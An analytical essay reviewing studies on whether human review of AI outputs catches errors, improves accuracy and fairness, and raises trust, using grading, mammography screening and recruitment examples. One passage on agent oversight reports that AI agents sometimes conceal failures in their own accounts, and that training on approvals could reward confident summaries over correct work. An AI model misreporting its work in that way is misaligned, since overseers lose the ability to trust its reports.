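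Adding reviewers doesn't always help. If three reviewers vote independently, and each has a probability *q* of recognising a cancerous cell, the majority is right with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below one-half. At a miss rate of 51.1%, *q* is 48.9%, and a majority of three does slightly worse than one person. Epping and colleagues found that when 10% of the cells were cancerous, the miss rate did rise as they went from one vote to seven. In the less extreme conditions, voting generally reduced errors.

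Expectations cause at least part of the effect. In a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the true share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied their share among the practice images that gave feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them than when 20% did, even though the images people had to label were no easier.

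The errors that a more accurate system still makes may be harder to recognise. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) tested whether people could spot false matches, in which commercial software wrongly judged that two photographs showed the same person. Even untrained reviewers significantly reduced these errors. But under stricter settings, the software made fewer false matches and reviewers caught a smaller share of those that remained.

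Reviewers' success also varied between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so a university can't predict how well its lecturers will catch a grading system's errors from the error rate alone. A system that sometimes gives full marks to a blank page is much easier to supervise than one that misgrades fluent essays by ten marks just as often.

The face recognition results and the prevalence effect suggest that the third row of the exam table is too optimistic in assuming that the lecturer still caught 60% of errors when the AI made only 20. If her hit rate fell to 30% and her false-alarm rate to 2%, she would correct six errors and introduce about 20 new ones, leaving 34. The lower false-alarm rate would help, but the students would still be better off without the review, with 20 errors instead of 34.

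### Fatigue and time pressure

When a lecturer gets tired, both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate are likely to fall, because approving a mark takes less effort than changing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar pattern, "approval fatigue", in which people who use AI agents stop paying close attention to the requests they approve.

In hospitals, ignoring the AI may take the least effort. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications repeated, and in which endoscopists responded less to AI prompts over a sequence of procedures. A tired tutor who gets 60 alerts a week about at-risk students may dismiss the correct ones along with the rest. He would appear to be overriding the system independently, but he would be no better at telling good alerts from bad.

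Time pressure affects how reviewers think as well as how much they can read. Mitchell and colleagues note that mentally overloaded people rely more on fast, intuitive judgement and don't easily switch to slower analysis mid-task. A lecturer who has approved 40 marks at ten seconds each may therefore not slow down for the 41st, even if it looks odd.

Paying reviewers more might keep them alert, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rose as the AI became more accurate. In the exam example, a lecturer who approves everything without reading it is right 92% of the time at first and 98% after the update, so she has less to lose by not looking.

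### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at the underlying task if they stop doing it themselves. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

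Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one, for example if doctors used the AI for those most likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they couldn't rule out seasonal changes or other trends. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly, and treats this one as an early signal. Three months is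 also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

If the decline is real, it matters for review because a doctor needs that unaided skill to find what the AI has missed. The same might be true of lecturers, although this study did not involve grading. A lecturer who marked by hand for 20 years can compare the AI's marks with earlier scripts, but a new teaching assistant who has only approved AI marks might not develop that experience.

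Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A university that plans to fall back on human marking when the AI performs poorly could find that few of its staff can still mark well.

### More actions than people can read

So far the reviewer has had one output per case to check. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it produces a result. Suppose a university uses an agent to process 1,000 transfer applications, and it takes 40 actions on each, such as opening a transcript, converting a grade, matching a course or emailing the applicant. Even at ten seconds each, checking all 40,000 actions would take a staff member 111 hours.

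A reviewer with 50 hours can read 45% of the agent's actions. Even if she catches 60% of the errors in those actions, she catches only 27% of all the agent's errors. If she read faster, she would cover more actions but probably catch a smaller share of the errors in them.

A reviewer might check only the final result for each applicant. If each action is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, about 18% of the applications will contain at least one wrong step. Some of these errors won't show in the result, and others will be too late to fix, such as an email telling an applicant that they needn't send a missing document.

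Mitchell and colleagues describe the shortcuts that people take instead of reading an agent's actions. Experienced software developers who supervise coding agents may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. An agent's own account of its work is also an unreliable substitute, since it sometimes conceals failures.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers training agents on users' approvals. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training could favour confident summaries over correct work and make the next error harder to catch. The researchers present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed the whole cycle.

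Higher accuracy may not make up for greater volume. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to develop, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. The agency could use a second AI to check the first, but if a person is still accountable for the result, someone with limited time has to verify the second AI's work.

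Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to overseeing agents as they did to judging search results, because they have to authorise an agent's actions while it is in the middle of a plan, rather than evaluate documents. Much of the paper's evidence on agents comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration, so it is weaker than the evidence from the medical experiments, but the limit on reading time applies however well people concentrate.

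The university could make the agent wait for approval before every action, which would keep a person in the loop but take at least the 111 hours. If the university lets the agent continue while the reviewer reads what she can, most of the actions take effect without her approval.

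## Whether people and AI together decide more accurately and more fairly

The second premise in the argument for human review is that reviewed decisions are better, which could mean better than decisions made by a person alone or better than those made by the AI alone. A lecturer who misses most of the AI's errors might still mark better with its help than by herself, or she might mark worse than the AI would have without her.

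Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the two together do better than either does alone. Suppose a lecturer would get 120 of 1,000 marks wrong by hand, the AI gets 80 wrong, and 95 are still wrong after she reviews the AI's marks. This is augmentation because 95 is fewer than 120, but it isn't synergy because the AI alone would have given students only 80 wrong marks.

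Once the university owns the AI system, human review is worth its cost only if the reviewed marks are better than the AI's own. If the AI marks better than the human reviewer, this requires synergy, meaning that the two together mark better than either would alone.

### What happened in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, yielded 370 effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If lecturers' scores on a test of marking accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 would mean a gain of 6.4 points.

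| Person and AI together, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI in the experiments did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Combining them improved results when the person was better than the AI, but worsened results by about half a standard deviation when the AI was better.

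The result in the last row is a concern for anyone who relies on human review, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a lecturer does when signing off an AI's marks.

The average also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a lecturer does when she picks a mark, and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as written feedback. Only 34 effect sizes came from open-ended tasks, however, and their true average could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

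Nearly all the variation in the synergy results came from differences between the experiments rather than chance, so a university can't use these averages to predict what would happen in its own exam. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small online jobs, and the researchers had mostly designed their own tasks.

### Fake hotel reviews and birds

One of the studies in the analysis gave people help from equally accurate AI on different tasks, with the same interface and the same pool of participants. On two of the tasks the results went in opposite directions:

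| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |

When people who were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews worked with an AI, their combined accuracy was four percentage points lower than the AI's alone. In a bird identification task, people were more accurate than the AI, and working with it raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

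A rough calculation shows how large that difference in judgement might have been. It assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the person keeps any answer they share. Their joint accuracy then depends on how often the person chooses the right answer when only one of them has it.

On the hotel reviews, the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. To end up at 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in only about 60% of them, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it. On the birds, the person would be right in 61% of the disagreements, but people must have picked the right answer in about 86%. Since that is more than they would have got right by always keeping their own answer, they must have had some sense of which photographs they had recognised and which they had guessed.

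A university could find out which of these cases its own exam resembles by having its lecturers mark a set of scripts without the AI, then comparing their marks and the AI's with careful marks from a panel. If the lecturers are worse than the AI at that kind of question, their review will probably make the final marks less accurate, unless they are unusually good at knowing when they are right.

### Newer studies, with language models

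Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to the latest studies, from 2022 and 2023. More capable systems might have closed the gap.

So far, people working with generative AI don't seem to outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The data release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

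I trust the signs of these estimates more than their exact sizes. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the synergy estimate comes from a small and possibly unusual subset. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Removing outliers shrank the loss to −0.20 but did not change its sign.

In the newer experiments, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is the stronger partner, outperforming that person is the same as synergy. The large gain that AI gave to better-performing people in the 2024 analysis may therefore not hold for generative AI.

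*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of only ten eligible studies. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians with a language model scored 4.88 percentage points higher than clinicians without one. But a new study's result would probably fall between −32 and +41 points, a range too wide to predict whether the model would help or hurt. Clinicians using a model didn't consistently beat the model alone.

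*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it, even though the model by itself scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured approach with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either assisted group. The trial therefore doesn't show that adding a clinician reduced the AI's accuracy, but there was no sign of improvement either.

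Decisions made with AI can also suffer when people trust it too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than most of them. Seeing the AI's output did not improve the radiologists' readings on average, because they gave it too little weight.

People and AI together can do better than either alone. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that combining separate diagnoses from physicians and language models was more accurate than relying on either group alone. However, nobody reviewed anyone else's work, so this is closer to Virginia Tech's use of independent scores than to a lecturer approving an AI's marks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study of explanations about end-of-life care, health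 professionals rated the medical validity of AI drafts revised by a physician above that of texts written by a physician or an AI alone. This is consistent with the better average result for creative tasks.

As AI improves, including a person could reduce accuracy more. In the hotel review example, if the AI's accuracy rose from 73% to 90% while people stayed at 55% and still picked the right side in only 60% of disagreements, the pair would reach about 77%. Including a person would then lower accuracy by 13 percentage points, up from four. To match the AI, people would need to pick the right side in 88% of disagreements. They would probably defer to a better AI more often, which would reduce the loss, but a reviewer who nearly always defers adds nothing.

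*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the published experiments. When someone can check whether a decision is correct, and AI is already better at making it, the human contribution "has repeatedly been negative" unless somebody deliberately designed the collaboration. This applies only where the AI is stronger, which we can't infer from its performance on other tasks.

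### A trial with 106,000 women

Participants in laboratory studies have little at stake. The best field evidence comes from the MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden. Its final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI support.

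The AI had two jobs, as Lund University explains. It gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them to look at. A person therefore read every scan. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the main figures:

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
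| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interval cancers, which appear between a clear scan and the next appointment, are a good test of screening because they include the tumours that readers missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, this difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was significant.

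That increase needs careful interpretation because the AI group had 65 more cancers in total, even though random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Standard screening may have missed some tumours that will surface after the two years, and some of the extra tumours might never have harmed anyone. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the standard group (93), screening would still have found 78.4% of its cancers, so most of the improvement comes from the extra detections rather than from fewer cancers appearing later.

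The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. That reduction alone would give a health service good reason to adopt the system, since patients did at least as well.

The trial's evidence for premise 2 is that radiologists with AI did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it. Like the supervised tutoring trial, it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes Gommers as saying that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". She is right, but the study isn't evidence against replacing them either, because it didn't test that.

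Unlike the Swedish trial, the British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI alone with radiologists. It tested Google's AI against the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 past mammograms. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared over the following 39 months, and the radiologists detected 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the radiologists' 95.2%. But the study compared the AI with only one reader per mammogram, while British screening normally uses more than one, and it didn't measure how well radiologists would have done with the AI's advice.

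One study evaluated radiologists working with AI, and the other evaluated AI alone. The studies used different systems, patients and follow-up periods, so we can't subtract one result from the other to find what the radiologists contributed.

### How closely AI graders match human markers

Accuracy is also hard to measure in university grading, because no independent test can confirm the right mark for an essay or open-ended answer the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Studies of AI grading usually compare the AI's marks with a human marker's, and human markers disagree with each other.

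Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, measured both kinds of disagreement. Their system grades machine-learning assignments in which students combine code, charts and written analysis. Two instructors independently graded the same five submissions, giving 130 pairs of scores, and the researchers compared both sets with the AI's. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement:

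| | Kappa | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| The two instructors | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| The AI and one instructor | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| The AI and the other instructor | 0.84 | 0.15 |

The AI agreed with each instructor more than the instructors agreed with each other, which happens whenever one marker's scores fall between those of two others. If the instructors differ by 0.24 points on average, no marker can average less than 0.12 points from both. The AI's average difference from each was 0.15 points, so it must nearly always have matched one of them or chosen a score in between.

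The AI was the best marker of the three if the right score lies between the two instructors' scores, which is a plausible guess when two competent people make different mistakes. But if both instructors were too generous to a certain kind of answer, the AI was too, and its high agreement with them would hide the fault. Hajizada and colleagues don't claim that the AI was superior, because five submissions are very few. The human graders had also helped to develop the system.

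Their larger comparison gave less favourable results. When the AI re-marked 171 old submissions from nine lab assessments, its totals differed from the teaching staff's by 4% to 20% of the available points, depending on the assessment. In the assessment with the 20% gap, the two sets of totals still had a correlation of 0.93, because the AI put students in nearly the same order despite giving quite different marks. Such differences would be harmless in a ranking but serious for a student near the pass mark, and a vendor who quotes only the correlation leaves them out.

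The AI also sometimes gave the same work different grades. The researchers graded the same 23 students' homework five times with each of several OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students an identical total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. The newer GPT-5 did so for only 13% of students, and one student's total varied by five points. The researchers could set the randomness to zero in the older model but not in GPT-5. A model that is stronger in general may therefore be a worse grader, and a university that upgrades should repeat its tests.

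Instructors in the live course reviewed every score before release, but the researchers didn't measure whether this made the scores more accurate. Studies of this kind can show that an AI marks about as well as a person, but not what a person adds by checking the AI's scores.

A university that wanted to test premise 2 for its own exam could take 200 scripts and have a panel settle the right marks. It would then compare the panel's marks with those of lecturers working unaided, those of other lecturers reviewing the AI's marks, and those of the AI alone. It should use a panel because, if it relied on a single marker, it would count the AI's correct marks as errors wherever that marker was wrong.

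### Fairness needs its own test

Human review can make AI marking more accurate but less fair. Suppose an AI marks 40 scripts too low, 20 by local students and 20 by international students. The lecturer corrects 15 of the local students' marks but only five of the international students', perhaps because she finds the local students' style easier to follow. The number of wrong marks falls from 40 to 20, but 15 of those 20 are on international students' scripts, whereas the AI's errors were split evenly between the two groups.

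The most detailed recent evidence comes from recruitment. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at the suggestions before searching the database or go straight to the search. They then contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

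The researchers divided women's chance of being contacted by men's, so that 1 means equal chances and anything lower means that women were less likely to hear from a recruiter:

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |
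| – of these, chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

On these figures, recruiters and AI together were fairer than either alone, which would be synergy in fairness. That would be rather surprising, since the AI was less fair than the recruiters.

A more ordinary explanation is that the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start, because recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's own top suggestions were slightly fairer for the vacancies where recruiters looked (0.710) than across all vacancies (0.699). Whatever caused that difference may also have made the recruiters' choices fairer.

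The evidence that recruiters corrected the AI is stronger, because it comes from the same vacancies. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates recruiters picked from its list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters made their picks without seeing names, photographs or gender. Kaya and Bogers think that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, and they found that the ratio rose with the attention a candidate received. The AI may have learned its bias from earlier recruiters, who could see photographs and names.

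A ratio of 0.854 still leaves women at a disadvantage, and it's an average over very different jobs; for electricians, the ratio was 0.59. The study also stops at the first contact, so it doesn't show who got hired.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although the participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

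The two results may be compatible because the tasks differed. A person accepting or rejecting recommendations sees one case at a time, and a single rejected woman is not evidence of discrimination. Jobindex's recruiters compared dozens of candidates for the same vacancy and could add people the AI had left out. But the Danish study wasn't randomised and the Commission's experiment didn't involve real applicants, so I'm not confident that the task explains the difference.

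People who review an AI's output can introduce bias as well as overlook it. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, which raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The participants were members of the public rather than judges, and the algorithm was simple by today's standards. The study matters now mainly because it shows that checking an AI for bias before deployment isn't enough, since bias can arise in how people use it.

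Correcting the AI's list before people choose from it has a similar limit. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which people chose from lists of candidates already balanced by gender. Participants' choices became less biased for some professions, but not for those where they had strong preferences of their own.

### Should a better AI decide alone?

Suppose a university has tested its AI grading system properly and found that it makes fewer errors than lecturers do, and that lecturers who review its marks add more errors than they remove. The case for releasing the marks unreviewed is then quite simple, because students want the right mark and review makes them less likely to get it. Review also takes time. Hajizada and colleagues put the cost of one AI grading run for a class of 23 at $2.41, while an instructor would need about ten hours to do the grading. A lecturer could spend those hours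 on teaching or on students who dispute their marks.

One reply is that "fewer errors" means fewer disagreements with some record of right answers, and that record can leave out what matters. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an algorithm that used spending on patients to estimate how much care they needed, and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. An algorithm like this could predict spending almost perfectly and still be wrong about need. Similarly, a grading system that matched past marks perfectly would undervalue whatever past markers undervalued. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people worsened the results when the AI was better than they were, but they limit that conclusion to the aspects of performance that researchers had measured.

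The AI may also lack context. It can't account for a missing page, a fire alarm halfway through the exam or a misprint in question 4 unless someone supplies that information. In the British mammography study, the system needed new thresholds when researchers installed it at 12 screening sites, because the live cases differed from the past ones. A university that stopped using human reviewers after one good test might not notice a similar change.

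Some disagreements are about values, so accuracy figures cannot settle them. Per 1,000 women, Google's AI found about 1.8 more cancers than the first radiologist and would have raised about nine more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models a similar trade-off on a larger scale. AI alone missed the fewest cancers (85 instead of 144) but produced many more false positives and raised costs.

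I find these replies convincing reasons to keep people involved, but weaker reasons to have someone check every output. People can choose the balance between missed cancers and false alarms once, when they set the threshold. A radiologist who departs from it whenever she feels uneasy will apply it inconsistently. Lecturers can put what they value into the marking scheme. If past marks are a poor standard, a lecturer trained on the same standard may not notice, and the Joint Research Centre's participants didn't correct the discrimination in front of them.

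Context is different because it varies from script to script, and a person may have information that the AI doesn't. A lecturer who knows that the scanner skipped a page has a good reason to overrule the AI, even if it usually marks more accurately than she does. If she only feels that a 58 should be a 62, and her judgement of such essays is less accurate than the AI's, she should probably keep the AI's mark.

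## Whether people trust a decision more when a human has reviewed it

The third premise in the case for human review is that people trust a decision more if a person has checked it. This could be true even if the reviewers correct nothing. A university might still ask its lecturers to sign off an AI's marks after finding that the lecturers don't improve the marks, because it expects students to trust them more.

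Few experiments directly measure trust in human-reviewed decisions. Most measure perceived fairness or perceived legitimacy, roughly people's willingness to accept a decision as valid. These are imperfect substitutes for trust, because a student might accept that an exam board followed a fair procedure and still not want her degree to depend on its marks.

The effect on trust also depends on what the reviewed marks replace. An announcement that lecturers will review AI marks could raise students' trust if those marks used to go out unchecked, but lower it if a lecturer used to mark every script by hand, because students would then be losing a marker and getting a reviewer instead.

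### What students think of AI and human feedback

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, studied feedback rather than marks. They analysed responses from 82 psychology students at a UK university, who each saw three versions of feedback on their own statistics assignment. A teaching assistant wrote one version and a language model wrote another. For the "co-produced" version, the model rewrote the assistant's comments. Students rated the feedback from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and again after they found out:

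| | Assistant | AI | Assistant, rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, source hidden | 3.17 | 4.12 | 4.03 |
| Usefulness, source revealed | 3.25 | 4.03 | 3.99 |
| Genuineness, source hidden | 3.19 | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Genuineness, source revealed | 3.32 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Credibility of the source | 4.18 | 3.28 | 4.04 |

Students found the AI's comments much more useful than the assistant's. Learning the source hardly changed this, but it made the AI's comments seem less genuine. The order reversed when students rated the credibility of the source itself, meaning how trustworthy, reliable and ethical it was. The assistant scored highest, even though students found the assistant's comments the least useful.

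Students found the feedback co-produced by a person and the AI about as useful as the AI's own feedback. However, they rated its source 0.76 points more credible than the AI alone, and almost as credible as the human assistant.

This supports premise 3 only indirectly, because the roles were reversed. The assistant wrote the comments and the AI revised them, whereas in human-in-the-loop review the AI writes and the person checks. Students may give much more credit to someone who read their work and wrote about it than to someone who approved what a machine had written. The students also compared all three sources side by side, which probably made the differences more noticeable, and the feedback did not include a mark.

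When Zhang and colleagues asked students to guess which versions of the comments were AI-written and which were co-produced, half got both wrong. The students mostly couldn't tell from the comments whether a person had been involved, so they had to rely on what the researchers told them. A student who reads that a lecturer has reviewed her mark also has to rely on what she is told.

In a large survey by Henderson and colleagues (2025), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, students also thought teachers' feedback more credible than AI's and better suited to their situation, though they found AI feedback easier to understand, more accessible and less risky. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which 87% of 114 Chinese university students preferred human feedback to ChatGPT's. However, students learning English in a six-week study preferred ChatGPT's feedback to their tutors'.

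Students can prefer human grading even when an AI gives them higher grades. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) gave 27 students a second assessment, from ChatGPT, of programming projects that teaching assistants had already graded. ChatGPT used the same marking criteria and gave higher grades overall. Students rated its feedback 4.2 out of 5 for fairness, but when they compared the two, 60% thought the assistants' feedback was fairer and 55% trusted it more. That 55% is only about 15 people, which is weak evidence about students in general.

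Some students thought the human assistants understood their effort and knew what the project required beyond the written criteria, and their comments suggest they wanted this from a person. One student complained that the AI had marked many features of a project as missing and given it 29 out of 68. Riahi and colleagues recommend human oversight partly for this reason, but didn't test whether it would make students trust the AI's grades more.

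Students may also accept AI for some purposes and not others. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI graded 155 introductory computing students' plain-English explanations of code. Some students first read how the grader worked, including that it was about as accurate as human graders. They rated its accuracy higher than the others did (0.90 compared with 0.59, on a scale from −2 to 2), but were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. Both groups preferred immediate feedback from the AI to delayed feedback from a person, and were keener to use it to prepare for exams than to have it grade them.

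These studies measured whether students prefer AI or human graders, but none had students judge an AI mark that a person had reviewed. A preference for human marking doesn't show how students would react to such a mark. A student who wants a teaching assistant to read her project may not be reassured by one who spent ten seconds approving the AI's mark.

### Experiments that add a person to the decision

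The evidence on adding a reviewer comes mostly from vignette experiments, in which people read short descriptions of imaginary decisions and rate them. In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), 294 people each rated 30 descriptions of a computer program making a public decision, such as which prisoners to release on parole or how to divide money between schools. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans. Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how much they agreed that "This decision is legitimate."

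| What people read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Humans decide | −8.7 |
| A program decides, with no notice to citizens and no oversight | −26.4 |
| A program decides, and the organisation tells citizens so | −3.9 |
| A program decides, and a professional oversees the decision | +8.9 |

Programs with human oversight got the only positive average rating, higher even than humans deciding alone. The largest difference, between oversight and nothing, overstates the effect of oversight because people in the "nothing" condition read that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, which makes it sound secretive. Compared with notice alone, oversight added about 13 points on a 200-point scale, or 11 after adjusting for the other details in the descriptions.

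The oversight consisted only of one sentence saying that the organisation had hired a professional. The paper gives two versions of the wording, one of which calls the person a "privacy professional", who might have no particular skill at spotting a wrong parole decision. Participants were not told how many cases the professional checked or whether the professional could change the result.

People preferred the overseen program even though they knew it made many mistakes, since every description gave an error rate, ranging from 10% to 50%. Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by about 10.8 points, almost as much as the 11 points that oversight added. On these figures, an overseen program that is wrong 30% of the time would seem about as legitimate as one that is wrong 20% of the time and has only a notice.

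That is a large gain from one sentence, especially as the descriptions never showed the professional correcting an error. Some people may have assumed that the professional would start correcting errors. Waldman and Martin found that the gain persisted on average when the program made errors, but they don't report whether it shrinks as errors rise. It could be much smaller for a program that is wrong half the time.

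Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, gave more detail about what the person did. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States, who each read about decisions on school admissions, police searches and where to place refugees. Each person saw only one of four arrangements, and rated its fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7:

| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
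|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who sees the computer's assessment and always does their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person who usually relies on the computer and sometimes does their own assessment | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer that nobody can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The pattern was similar in all three settings, including school admissions. People rated decisions 0.56 points fairer than those made by the computer alone when a person always made their own assessment, and 0.20 points fairer when a person only sometimes did so. So people care how much work the reviewer does, if they are told about it. They also rated occasional human checks about as fair as a decision made entirely by a person, which might encourage a university that plans to review only some of its AI's marks.

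The combination with the most human work scored higher than a person alone, seemingly because people expected it to be more accurate. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy, this advantage became small and statistically uncertain. But people's dislike of the computer alone stayed about the same after the adjustment, so they must have objected to something besides its mistakes.

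### Experiments in which oversight made no difference

Two other experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between fully automated decisions and decisions with human oversight. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe both in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, one by Wang and colleagues and one of their own from 2023.

Human supervision made no significant difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment, even though a person supervised every decision. It also made no significant difference in the 2023 experiment, but too little supervision could explain that result, because the person supervised only the cases in which the AI had low confidence, as in confidence-based routing.

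The effect may be small enough to miss. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculated that, with about 400 people in each group, they had a good chance of detecting only differences of 0.27 points or more, even by a lenient standard. The benefit of occasional checks was only 0.20 points, which a smaller experiment could easily have missed. A non-significant result is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence that oversight does nothing.

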